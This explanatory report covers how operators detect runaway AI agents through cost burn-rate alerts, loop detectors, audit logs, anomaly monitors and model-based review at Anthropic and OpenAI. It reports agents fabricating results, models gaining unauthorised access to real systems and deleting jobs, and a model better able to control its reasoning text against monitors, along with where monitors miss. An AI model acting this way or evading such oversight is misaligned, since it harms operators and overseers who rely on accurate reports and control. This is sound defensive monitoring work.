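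Very small budgets can cause false alarms. Google gives the example of a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, where a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget and triggers an immediate page. Agent spending has the same problem. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports median costs of $0.44 to $2.47 a run for four leading agents on 89 tasks. With a budget of $20 a month, the one-hour threshold is 40 cents, so one ordinary run could trigger a page. The budget has to be at least $124 to keep a $2.47 run below the threshold.

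Google suggests monitoring small services as a group or sending them artificial requests. Combining several agents' budgets makes the figures steadier but makes one runaway harder to notice. For an agent, an artificial request would be a small test task with a known cost and answer, given at regular intervals. The test could reveal a broken tool that all runs share, but it might succeed while a real run loops.

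Google's thresholds can also be impossible to reach if agents often fail. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an experiment in which agents tried to turn their abilities into cheap programs, 8 of 60 runs exhausted their token budgets without delivering the required output. If an operator sets the error budget at that 13% failure rate, the burn rate would be only 7.5 even if every run failed. The one-hour rule could then never send a page, and the six-hour rule would send one only if 80% of runs failed. Operators who count failed tasks therefore need lower burn-rate thresholds than Google's.

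Operators have to choose a budget for a new kind of task without any cost history. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 coding problems, running each model four times per problem. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases token use differed 30-fold. Higher spending didn't reliably produce better results, and in the expensive runs the models more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

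A trial run can provide a rough baseline. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that the cost of repeated runs with identical instructions varied by a factor of only 1.34. One 11-cent trial predicted the cost of the same task under other instructions and settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without a trial. A limit of five times the trial's cost would probably let most useful runs finish, though not the most extreme ones Bai and colleagues describe.

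Asking the agent for an estimate works less well. In Bai and colleagues' tests, models' predictions of their own token use correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most and were systematically too low. *TokenCast* (2026) instead forecasts the remaining tokens during the run and updates the forecast as calls finish. An operator could use this forecast to send an alert when the expected total exceeds the budget, before the agent has spent the money. SRE teams already do something similar when they predict that a disk will fill up in four hours.

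Any baseline can quickly go out of date. At JetBrains, a newly released model accounted for 45% of all token use within two weeks.

### SRE guidance for agents

*AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues about agents that help run its services, recommends rate limits and circuit breakers designed for agents, to prevent runaway loops and excessive resource use. It gives no burn rates or spending thresholds. It also acknowledges that conventional alerts mostly detect known kinds of failure. Google supplements them with Detectr, a system that groups user complaints to identify outages. Detectr would help with an agent that gives customers bad answers, but a loop that only wastes money may cause no complaints.

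Google has also changed its position on learned thresholds. *Monitoring Distributed Systems* says Google avoids "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds. *AI in SRE*, a shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser, says Google is adding anomaly detection because fixed thresholds are hard to set for services with varied workloads. Agents vary at least as much, but the white paper warns that an anomaly in noisy data often doesn't mean that anyone is worse off. A burn-rate rule at least ensures that enough money is involved to be worth somebody's time.

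Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a software package in public preview, comes closest to the spending rules described here. One example objective, meant to catch runaway tool loops, is to keep the average cost per task below 50 cents over 24 hours. Its sample settings send an alert at a burn rate of 2 and a page at 10.

The daily average is a weak test for a busy agent. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks a day at 30 cents each, a runaway can waste about $200 before the average reaches 50 cents. The sample code also caps each task at $2, but it checks an estimate before the task and records the real cost only afterwards. Both checks could miss a loop that never finishes, so an operator would need to record costs during the run.

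*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes an error budget for agents that counts cost overruns together with policy breaches, hallucinated actions and ordinary failures. The agent is allowed less autonomy as the remaining budget shrinks. An agent with a 99% target may make 100 bad decisions in 10,000. If each overrun counts as one bad decision, wasting $50,000 uses no more of the error budget than wasting 50 cents, so operators still need a separate budget in dollars.

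Operators have few reliability targets to copy from the AI companies. Nobl9, which sells software for managing SLOs, reports that no AI lab publishes a numerical reliability target for its agents or commits to an error budget.

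## Which traces of an agent's behaviour show trouble first?

An agent's steps usually show trouble before its costs do. In the invented Friday case, the agent sent 40,000 identical queries in 60 hours, or one every 5.4 seconds. A rule that sends an alert at the fourth identical query would have caught the loop after about 16 seconds, when it had cost 24 cents. Several popular agent programs include such rules, but the rules miss loops in which the wording keeps changing, and most restart their count with each new session.

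### Signals available at each step

| Signal | What the software records | When a rule can read it | What it catches | What causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | Tool, arguments and sometimes the result | At the call | Exact loops | Polling, rerunning tests |
| Similar outputs | The text of each message, or a hash of it | After each message | Agents that repeat themselves | Standard replies, status reports |
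| No change of state | Files, database rows or page contents | After each step | Activity that achieves nothing | Reading, research, waiting |
| Tokens and duration | Running totals for the run | Tokens after each model response, time at any moment | Any long loop, eventually | Unusually large tasks |
| Child agents | Each child's parent and original run | When a child starts | Fan-outs | Planned batches |
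| Retries | Failed calls to each tool | After each failure | Repeated errors | Short outages |
| Cloud audit events | Server launches and model calls | Usually within minutes | Over-provisioning, stolen keys | Planned large jobs, automatic scaling |

Retries need a separate count because an agent trying to fix an error often changes its arguments. The accounting agent kept trying to correct a record, so its thousands of calls may not have been identical. If each attempt failed, a count of the formatting tool's failures, whatever the arguments, would have reached ten within seconds. During a short outage, an alert based on this count would go off for every agent using the affected service, unless the operator groups the alerts by tool.

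Some repeated model calls never appear among the agent's steps. In the open-source project Bisheng, Hou and colleagues found a loop inside the code that connects the agent to its model. The loop calls the model again as long as the model keeps requesting web searches. A detector that monitors only the agent's steps would probably record one very long call, so the operator would need a time limit on single calls to catch the loop.

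The number of levels of child agents can be more informative than the total number of children. An agent with 50 reports to summarise may reasonably start 50 helpers, but a helper that starts its own helpers is suspicious immediately. Both measures require that every child is labelled with the identifier of the original run. Without it, the Codex run that turned a check of one module's interface into 826 child tasks could look like 826 ordinary tasks.

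A limit on total tokens or time catches any kind of loop, but only after the run has used more than a normal run would. If 1% of successful runs of a task take longer than 40 minutes, an alert at 40 minutes will be a false alarm for those runs, and a run that loops from the start will go unnoticed for 40 minutes.

Checking whether anything changes between repeated calls can distinguish useful repetition from a loop. In *Browser_subagent getting stuck in a screenshot loop on static pages*, a user describes a browser agent that kept taking identical screenshots of a page that never changed. In *How to disable loop detection?*, the code editor Cursor ended a session for "unrecoverable" looping because its agent kept taking screenshots to check its moves in a game. Both agents repeated the same kind of call, but only the game's screen would have changed, so comparing the screenshots could have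 prevented the false alarm.

A detection rule should compare the current state with several earlier states, not just the previous one. An agent that edits a file, reruns a test and undoes the edit changes the file twice in each cycle, so a rule that checks only the previous state would miss that the file keeps returning to an earlier version.

The right measure of state depends on the task. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that process tables of data. The monitor uses simple thresholds, without calling a model, to flag cost overruns and sudden jumps in the number of rows or missing values.

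### A small loop detector

This detector combines a rule about repetition with one about progress. The operator chooses a measure of progress external to the agent, such as the number of records merged. When the agent sends a message instead of calling a tool, the detector uses the message text as the key for identifying repetition.

```
recent = []      # the last 10 steps of this run
idle = 0         # steps since the last measured progress

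after each step:
    key = (tool, arguments, result)
    add key to recent and keep only the newest 10
    if recent contains key 4 times:
        alert("repeating")

    if progress has increased:
        idle = 0
    else:
        idle = idle + 1
        if idle == 30:
            alert("no progress")
```

| Case | Repetition rule | Progress rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent repeats one query and gets the same result | Alert at step 4 | Alert at step 30 |
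| Two agents keep asking each other for clarification in new words | No alert | Alert at step 30 |
| An agent checks an unfinished software build once a minute for 40 minutes and always gets "pending" | False alarm at step 4 | False alarm at step 30 |

The repetition rule also catches short cycles. If an agent alternates between two calls, the alert comes at step 7, and for a cycle of three calls it comes at step 10. The rule misses a cycle of four calls, because no call occurs four times in ten steps.

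Suppose one message in the two-agent exchange is "Could you clarify section 3.2?" and a later one is "Please explain what section 3.2 means." The messages share only two of their nine distinct words. A similarity threshold low enough to catch them would also flag agents that were making good progress on section 3.2. Recognising that the questions mean the same thing generally takes a second language model. The progress rule doesn't depend on what the messages mean. If each message takes 20 seconds, the rule sends an alert after ten minutes. Even at $178 an hour, the highest estimate for the market-research loop, the loss by then would be only about $30.

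Polling needs different treatment because the agent is supposed to repeat the same check. PraisonAI's *Doom loop detection*, a guide to another agent toolkit, gives a status check that returns "pending" ten times as an example of a loop, but a slow, healthy build would look the same. The operator could exempt the status check from both rules and set a deadline instead, such as two hours for a build that normally takes 40 minutes. Without the deadline, an agent could wait indefinitely for a build that had crashed.

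Small differences between calls can also hide an exact loop. If every call includes the current time, no two calls match. *Doom-loop detection*, OpenRouter's guide to a feature in its agent toolkit, lists this as a known gap. A developer can fix this by specifying which inputs the software should compare.

### The rules in popular agent programs

OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* and OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describe rules that are on by default in those two open-source agents. OpenRouter's detector is off by default, and AG2's *LoopDetector* is an optional part of a framework for building multi-agent systems. The coding agent Crush defines its rule in a short source file, *loop_detection.go*, and OpenCode, another coding agent, describes its rule in its settings guide.

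| Program | What triggers the rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The same tool and arguments 3 times in a row, then 20 | A note to the model at 3, the end of the turn at 20 |
| OpenHands | The same action and result 4 times, the same action with errors 3 times, 3 agent messages in a row, or two alternating actions | The program can halt the run |
| AG2 | The same tool and arguments 3 times in a row | A warning |
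| Crush | The same call and result more than 5 times in the last 10 steps | The function reports a loop |
| OpenCode | The same tool and arguments 3 times in a row | The program can ask the user for approval |
| OpenRouter | The same inputs to a tool in repeated turns, up to a threshold the developer sets | The developer chooses, from recording the loop to stopping the run |

These rules give different results when an agent alternates between two calls. In OpenClaw, AG2 and OpenCode, the count restarts whenever the call changes, so the rule never triggers. Crush counts each call five times in ten steps, but its rule requires six. OpenRouter's count continues when the agent uses other tools in between, so it catches alternation between two tools but not between two sets of inputs to the same tool. It could also flag a coding agent that usefully reruns the same test command after every edit.

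OpenHands has a rule for alternation. Its guide sets the threshold at six cycles, but a 2025 copy of the OpenHands source code checks only the last six steps, which is three cycles.

Detecting a loop also depends on which parts of each step the software compares. OpenHands includes the agent's stated reasoning, so an agent that repeats a command but words its reasoning differently each time can fail to trigger the rule. The 2025 code can also make the opposite error, because it treats two results as equal if the command and exit code match, even when the output has changed from "41% done" to "57% done".

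An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* had separate detectors for repetition, polling and alternation. They compared results and ignored details that always change, such as process numbers, but they were off by default. The current rule doesn't catch alternation or compare results, but it is on by default, and it skips tools that repeat by design, which avoids many false alarms from polling.

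None of these rules reliably catches the two-agent exchange. OpenClaw, AG2, Crush and OpenCode count tool calls, and two agents that only send each other messages may not make any. OpenRouter checks text, but only for exact repeats.

Even when a rule detects a loop, its first response may not stop it. *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a forum post about an older model, describes an agent that kept adding the same product to a shopping cart. The tool began returning an error that repeated calls with the same arguments weren't allowed, but the model kept making them. A note to the model at the third repetition might have had as little effect. AG2 warns the operator only once for each repeated call in a session, so an operator who dismisses the warning won't get another about the same loop.

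Some widely used agents may have no such rule. A comment in *loop_guard.rs*, a source file in the smaller project koda_core, says that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and rely on the model instead. The comment is second-hand and undated, so it may no longer be true.

### Loops that keep opening new sessions

A limit on each session can't stop a loop that spreads its work over many sessions. *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, by nerudek_vibecoder, describes such a loop in May 2026. A coordinating agent found a new agent on the developer's network and sent it a welcome message with instructions. The new agent kept losing its connection, and each time it reappeared, the coordinator sent the message again, about every 60 to 90 seconds. Each message opened a new session, which loaded thousands of tokens of instructions, replied and closed.

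In about 15 hours, the loop made 5,080 requests and used roughly 400 million input tokens. At the stated pace it sent 600 to 900 messages, so each message led to about six to eight requests and used 440,000 to 660,000 tokens. The loop would never have reached a limit of a million tokens per session. Nothing limited the number of sessions, so a per-session limit could not have capped total use.

The small detector has the same weakness because its list of recent steps starts empty in each run. AG2 clears its history for each new session, and OpenClaw restarts its count whenever new user input arrives. OpenClaw's earlier version limited its history to one run so that a scheduled job making the same call every hour would not look like a loop.

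The count therefore has to persist after the session ends. The program that forwards the messages could count identical ones from the same sender, and the third copy would arrive two to three minutes after the first. The developer's fix similarly makes the forwarding program ignore duplicates for a set period.

Token use would have been a much clearer sign of this loop than cost. The loop used about 27 million tokens an hour, more than six times the average hourly rate on one of the developer's busy days. But because the developer used DeepSeek, a cheap provider, it cost only $22.97 in total, or about $1.53 an hour. With a $3,000 monthly budget, none of the burn-rate rules would have triggered an alert. The developer estimates that the same requests would have cost about $2,090 at OpenAI's prices. At those prices, the one-hour rule would have paged someone after 26 minutes.

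The developer checked the usage dashboard once a day, and all the health checks passed. The reported times are slightly inconsistent. The developer saw 262 million tokens on the dashboard at 08:03 on 24 May and found another 134 million the next morning. The loop seems to have continued after the developer first noticed the spending. If it ran without a break, it lasted longer than 15 hours.

### Cloud audit events

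Amazon's audit log, CloudTrail, delivers records of actions such as server launches about five minutes after they happen, on average, but AWS does not guarantee that time, according to its *Working with CloudTrail log files*. A customer reports longer delays for failed logins in *Why does CloudTrail take 10-15 minutes to log IAM user ConsoleLogin failures*. On Microsoft's cloud, the delay ranges from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, according to Azure's *Data ingestion time*.

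A rule that flagged any launch of more than 16 processors with the agent's credentials would have caught the DN42 agent's 48-processor servers after about five minutes. At $272 an hour, the agent would have spent about $23 by then, or $68 if the alert had taken 15 minutes. By the time an AWS budget alert arrived, it would have spent about $4,450 in the middle case.

InfoQ recommends that operators set up alerts for server launches, new installations from a template and model calls before they give an agent its first credential. An alert for new installations would have given another warning each time the DN42 agent duplicated its setup. At the agency whose keys were stolen, an alert for calls to any model except Haiku could have exposed the attackers within minutes.

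Planned jobs and automatic scaling also launch large machines, so the operator needs a list of expected launches. Audit events are less useful for machines that an agent fails to turn off, because the log shows the launch but may show nothing during the idle week that follows. To catch these machines, the operator can set an expiry time for each one at launch and check whether it is still running after that time.

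### Monitors trained only on healthy runs

To write a loop rule, somebody has to describe the failure in advance. Dubey tested monitors that instead learn what healthy runs look like and flag departures from them. The tests used 2,823 recorded runs by small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The software records 43 numbers for each step. Thirty-two describe the text, based on its three-character fragments, and four summarise how improbable the chosen tokens were according to the model. The rest cover the type of action, how long it took, the length of the output and whether an error occurred. Leaving out the token probabilities made almost no difference, so the method also works with model providers that don't supply them. Later versions add measures of the agent's behaviour and of the content that tools return.

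The main monitor is a small neural network trained on healthy runs to predict the next step's numbers. During a live run, it adds up its prediction errors using CUSUM, the method that detected small increases in spending. It keeps separate sums for the text, the token probabilities and the actions, and raises an alarm when any sum passes a threshold. Dubey set the threshold so that about 5% of healthy validation runs would exceed it. Training takes 1.7 seconds, and checking a step takes less than a millisecond.

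Dubey introduced failures into runs to measure detection. The table gives the range of results across up to nine sets of runs with real tools.

| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Malformed data | 5–50% |
| Wrong document | 0–20% |

Adding a check on content raised detection of corrupted data and documents from 27% to 58% across a larger group of tests. Monitors that flag surprising steps still missed slow drift away from the goal, because each step closely resembled the last.

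Dubey doesn't report average delays for each type of failure. In the example runs, looping, tool errors, a change of goal and corrupted content each raised an alarm one step after onset. Other results suggest that detection often takes longer. On AFTraj-2K, a public collection of agent runs, the monitor detected about half of the failures when the run continued for at least nine steps after onset, but none when it continued for three or fewer. It caught only 4.8% overall, because 61% of the failing runs ended within three steps of onset. Runaway agents usually continue for much longer, so missing failures in short runs should matter less for them.

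False alarms occur in healthy runs, so the false-alarm rate can't be broken down by type of failure. In one test at the agents' normal settings, the monitor caught 54% of failures but also flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). At those rates, an operator with 1,000 runs a day, of which 10 fail, would get about five correct alerts and 170 false ones, so about 3% of alerts would be correct.

The false-alarm rate can be much higher after a change of model. When Dubey trained the monitor on one model's runs and used it on another's, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones barely more often than chance. Retraining it on the new model's runs restored its performance. If an operator's staff adopt new models as quickly as JetBrains's engineers, the operator would have to collect new healthy runs almost immediately.

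### Fabricated results and simple checks

Dubey also planned to test whether the monitors could detect agents that make up results, and decided before collecting the data that this would require at least 10 such cases. The 55 runs produced only two, so Dubey makes no claim about detection. Even if the monitors had caught both, that would have been compatible with a true detection rate of 16%. In a smaller, earlier set of runs, the monitors had caught one of three fabrications.

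Two simple checks worked better than the monitor. One recalculates the agent's stated total from the results its tools returned, and the other confirms that the agent made every call the task required. In the test where the monitor caught 54% of failures, the two checks together caught 96% and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so the 120 runs collected later are a fairer test. In those, the checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

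The checks caught all 26 fabrications that Dubey deliberately provoked. But the checks only suit tasks with a known list of required calls and a total that software can recalculate, and many agent tasks have neither.

The check that compares each tool result with the forms that tool can return can also detect some runaways. It flagged 44% of the looping runs and none of 1,825 healthy ones.

### Repairing a run after an alarm

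Dubey used the checks to detect failed runs and to repair them. The software returned each run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Dubey compared several ways of doing this on 55 runs with wrong answers, repeating each three times.

| What the agent received after going back | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, only another attempt | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
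| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The details of the error, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Telling the agent which check it had failed was the only method that clearly worked better than just letting it try again, after Dubey corrected for testing several methods at once. The agent did at least as well without the error's details, even though those details included the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It fixed 25 failed runs, broke no successful ones, and used about one extra model call per run.

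The 45% doesn't apply to runaway agents, because most of these failures were wrong answers in finished runs. In a separate set of 25 live runs with failures introduced on purpose, retrying fixed four of five changes of goal. It didn't help with loops or tool errors, because the agent called the same broken tool again. Early detection was still useful, because a circuit breaker stopped a loop after 10 steps when it would have run for 30.

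### Finding loops before they run

Some loops are visible in an agent's code before anyone runs it. Hou and colleagues built a scanner that translates Python programs written with any of eight agent frameworks into a common description, then maps how model calls, tools, message histories and retries lead to one another. If a path returns to its starting point and includes a paid call or a growing history, the scanner checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

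An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model might never produce the right output.

This analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 of the 6,549 projects. A language model discarded those with adequate limits or no real agent loop, leaving 74 that the researchers reviewed by hand. The 47 projects with confirmed loops are about 0.7% of the total, but that share doesn't measure how often agents run away in practice.

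One confirmed case was in NVIDIA's example code for a virtual assistant. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. The program doesn't limit the number of attempts, and each one makes the conversation longer.

All six false positives had limits, but in forms the scanner did not detect. One combined a retry limit with a timeout. The language-model filter was also inconsistent. Three passes over the same candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops, so one scan can miss a loop that another would report.

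The researchers looked for missed loops by comparing the scanner with Codex and with direct questions to a language model. They checked 239 extra locations that these methods had flagged and found seven real loops. But they ran the comparison only on the 264 projects where the scanner had already found a candidate, so the number of loops it missed in the other 6,285 projects is unknown.

The scanner doesn't cover other programming languages, and it has trouble with custom schedulers and stopping rules that depend on outside systems. It would probably have flagged a two-agent conversation with no turn limit, like the market-research loop, since 14 of the 68 confirmed cases were multi-agent conversations of that kind. But it would probably have missed the repeated welcome messages, because that loop ran through an unstable network connection and several separate programs.

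A scan takes about 31 seconds per project on average, so developers could run one whenever they change the code. Scanning can remove some loops before they cost any money, but the operator still needs to count calls, retries and sessions while the agent runs.

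## Can a second model reading the agent's steps catch what counters miss?

A second language model can often recognise that an agent has strayed from its task, even when its calls are varied, cheap and successful. In an October 2026 test, a model that reviewed every action flagged 82% of harmful runs. Reviewing only selected actions flagged 73% and used less than a third of the tokens. AI companies now review much of their own agents' work this way, but they publish more about how many steps they review than about how long detection takes.

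An agent assigned to compare a supplier's prices might start probing the supplier's login page. It could send 60 different web requests in 20 minutes, get a response to each one and spend less than a dollar. Repetition rules and burn-rate alerts would miss this. A reviewing model that receives the task along with the latest requests can detect that guessing passwords has nothing to do with comparing prices.

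A reviewer instructed to check only whether the latest action is harmful could approve all 40,000 of the Friday agent's queries, because reading a database harms nobody. To catch loops, the reviewer also needs instructions to check whether the action helps finish the task, and it needs to see enough earlier steps to judge.

### When to review

| Steps reviewed | Delay | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
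| Every step, before it runs | None, if the reviewer judges correctly | Highest, and the agent waits at each step | All steps |
| Every step, afterwards | From seconds to days, depending on the queue | About as many tokens, but no waiting | All steps, after any harm |
| A random sample | The wait for a sampled step, plus the queue | In proportion to the sample | Poor for short episodes |
| Steps that a cheap rule selects | None if the review comes before the step runs | Depends on the rule | Only what the rule selects |

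Waiting adds up. If each review takes three seconds, an agent with 1,000 steps spends 50 minutes waiting for approval.

Sampling avoids the wait but can be slow to catch a stray agent. Suppose an agent takes a step every 20 seconds and has permanently strayed from its task. With a 5% sample, the reviewer receives the first stray step after about seven minutes on average. With a 0.2% sample, that takes nearly three hours, and with a 0.02% sample, more than a day. If the agent does all its damage in one step, a 5% sample has a 5% chance of including that step.

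The odds of seeing a given step improve if the reviewer reads the whole prompt, which includes the record of earlier steps. With a 25% sample of calls, a step followed by ten more calls has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one reviewed prompt. This helps people find damage but not prevent it.

### A test of selective review

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested the last of these arrangements in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. Their "gate", a set of rules that take little compute, checks each action before it runs. Some rules look at one action, such as a shell command of a certain form. Others look for a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's record followed by an attempt to send data out.

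When a rule matches, an auditing model receives the task, the agent's recent steps and a description of the rule. It rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious rating or three suspicious ones, and in live use it would then block the action and shut the agent down.

The researchers didn't write the rules by hand. They started with a single rule that selected every action able to change something or send information out. Another model then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions together over five rounds, using examples of missed and falsely flagged runs. The researchers kept a revision only if it raised this score:

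score = share of harmful runs flagged − share of safe runs flagged − 0.1 × (token cost / original token cost).

They tested the result on OpenAgentSafety, a public set of office tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press an agent to do something unsafe. The test used 149 recorded runs, 81 harmful and 68 safe, by older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. None of the test tasks had appeared during tuning.

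| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than full review. It also falsely flagged four safe runs instead of eight, but chance could explain much of that difference. The original gate reviewed most actions and still caught only 37% of harmful runs, which suggests that the auditor's instructions matter at least as much as which actions it reviews.

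Zhang and colleagues examined ten harmful runs that only full review caught. In five, the gate skipped the action that would have exposed the run. Its rules didn't cover two commands or an agent's final report, and the log identified two browser clicks only by number, so no rule could tell what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Better rules could fix at most half of these misses. Full review missed another 15 harmful runs.

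The 72.8% also depends on the researchers' choice to count refusals as flags. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's safeguards sometimes refused to process a request because the agent's record contained harmful material. Refusals alone account for 14 of the gate's 59 detections. Without refusals, the gate would have caught at least 55.6% of harmful runs, and full review at least 64.2%. Counting refusals is reasonable for an operator, since only one safe run triggered one in the gated test, but a different provider's model might not refuse in the same cases.

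The false alarm rate also varied. In an earlier validation set, the tuned gate flagged 8 of 33 safe runs (24.2%) because several harmless runs were repeatedly rated suspicious.

All these figures are rates per run and don't measure how quickly problems were flagged. The researchers replayed finished runs and counted a flag anywhere in the run as a detection. The runs were short, about eight actions each, and the test covered harmful actions, not loops that waste money.

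Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring timing in two simulations, where an attacker tried to obtain a secret key or have a data store destroyed. The auditor flagged all 20 attacks at the harmful action. It raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs, but those runs were an easy test because they included few sensitive operations.

### What Anthropic reviews

Anthropic gave detailed figures in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the work of most employees' agents afterward, using two monitors. One read only the agent's latest response, including its reasoning, and the other also read the preceding record.

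| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Response only | All |
| Other responses with reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Calls that take an action, from the most common agent programs | Response and record | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Response and record | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Response and record | A further 0.02% |

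The second monitor also read everything the first one flagged. Each flagged roughly 1% of what it read. A second stage then discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags and summarised the rest, and researchers read about 50 agent records a week. At those rates, 100,000 reviewed exchanges would produce 1,000 flags, and the second stage would keep 50. Anthropic planted five test records in a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four.

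The system found several of Mythos Preview's most dangerous actions, along with some dishonesty that nobody had noticed. It also flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. As with the Friday email, these early alerts didn't lead to detection. The second stage did not pass them on to a person, probably because it concentrated on more dangerous behaviour.

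*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's next report, describes another case, in which Anthropic neither logged nor monitored an employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started helpers that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. People discovered the agents because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm it.

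The "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also uses a model to review actions before they run. Ordinary file edits inside the project and read-only actions skip the review, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. For other actions, the model first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length about anything it would block. In tests on employees' real activity, this second step cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%. But it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on just 52 examples. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

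Auto mode has stopped at least one potentially expensive mistake at Anthropic. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent in a long session that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

### What OpenAI reviews

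OpenAI's Codex uses a simpler gate. It normally works in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach, and a second model reviews only requests to go outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

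The reviewer also blocked 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. But it would never review a loop that stayed inside the sandbox.

By late 2025, OpenAI also had a model reviewing every internal pull request (a proposed code change), according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025). These reviews can catch bad work from an agent, but an agent that loops for a weekend may never submit any code.

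Monitoring covered research work less well. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident says the company's monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding use rather than research workloads. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a research evaluation. Similarly, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but had generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. In three incidents in an outside evaluator's environment, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

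Both companies have since widened their coverage. Anthropic added a monitor to its own cyber evaluations that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools, and it believes the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Its goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags concerning activity, and to page them at any hour for the most severe alerts. The 30 minutes don't include any time before the monitor flags the activity.

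### Cost, false alarms and misleading reasoning

Reviewing everything is expensive. OpenAI says its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If prices were proportional to computing power, monitoring an agent that costs $40 an hour in model charges would add $8 an hour.

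Based on the token counts from Zhang and colleagues, full review would cost a smaller operator roughly 19 cents a run, and the tuned gate roughly 6 cents. These estimates use GPT-5.6 Sol's list prices, with cached text at a tenth of the normal price. Review at these prices could be worthwhile for an agent that can delete a database, but not for one that costs 10 cents a run and can't do much harm.

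A runaway agent also raises the cost of review. At the same prices, 40,000 reviews of the Friday agent's identical queries would cost about $940, on top of the $2,400 for the loop itself. A repetition rule should run first, so that the operator pays for a model's review only when the steps differ.

The damage from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Shutting down every flagged agent, as Zhang and colleagues propose, would have ended nearly a quarter of the safe runs in their validation set. Claude Code instead tells the agent why the reviewer refused an action and lets it try something else, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it brings in the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

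People don't necessarily review an agent's steps better than a model does. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each of them one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

A harder problem is that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what it does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than reading its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI later found that models struggled to control this text even when told that someone was monitoring it. But *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI's newer model, Astra, is better at controlling its reasoning text and at working without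 any. It also quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

One approach is to have the reviewer judge only what the agent does. Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left them out partly so that an agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and found that including them made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. The drawback is that the reviewer can't always determine where a detail came from. If an agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

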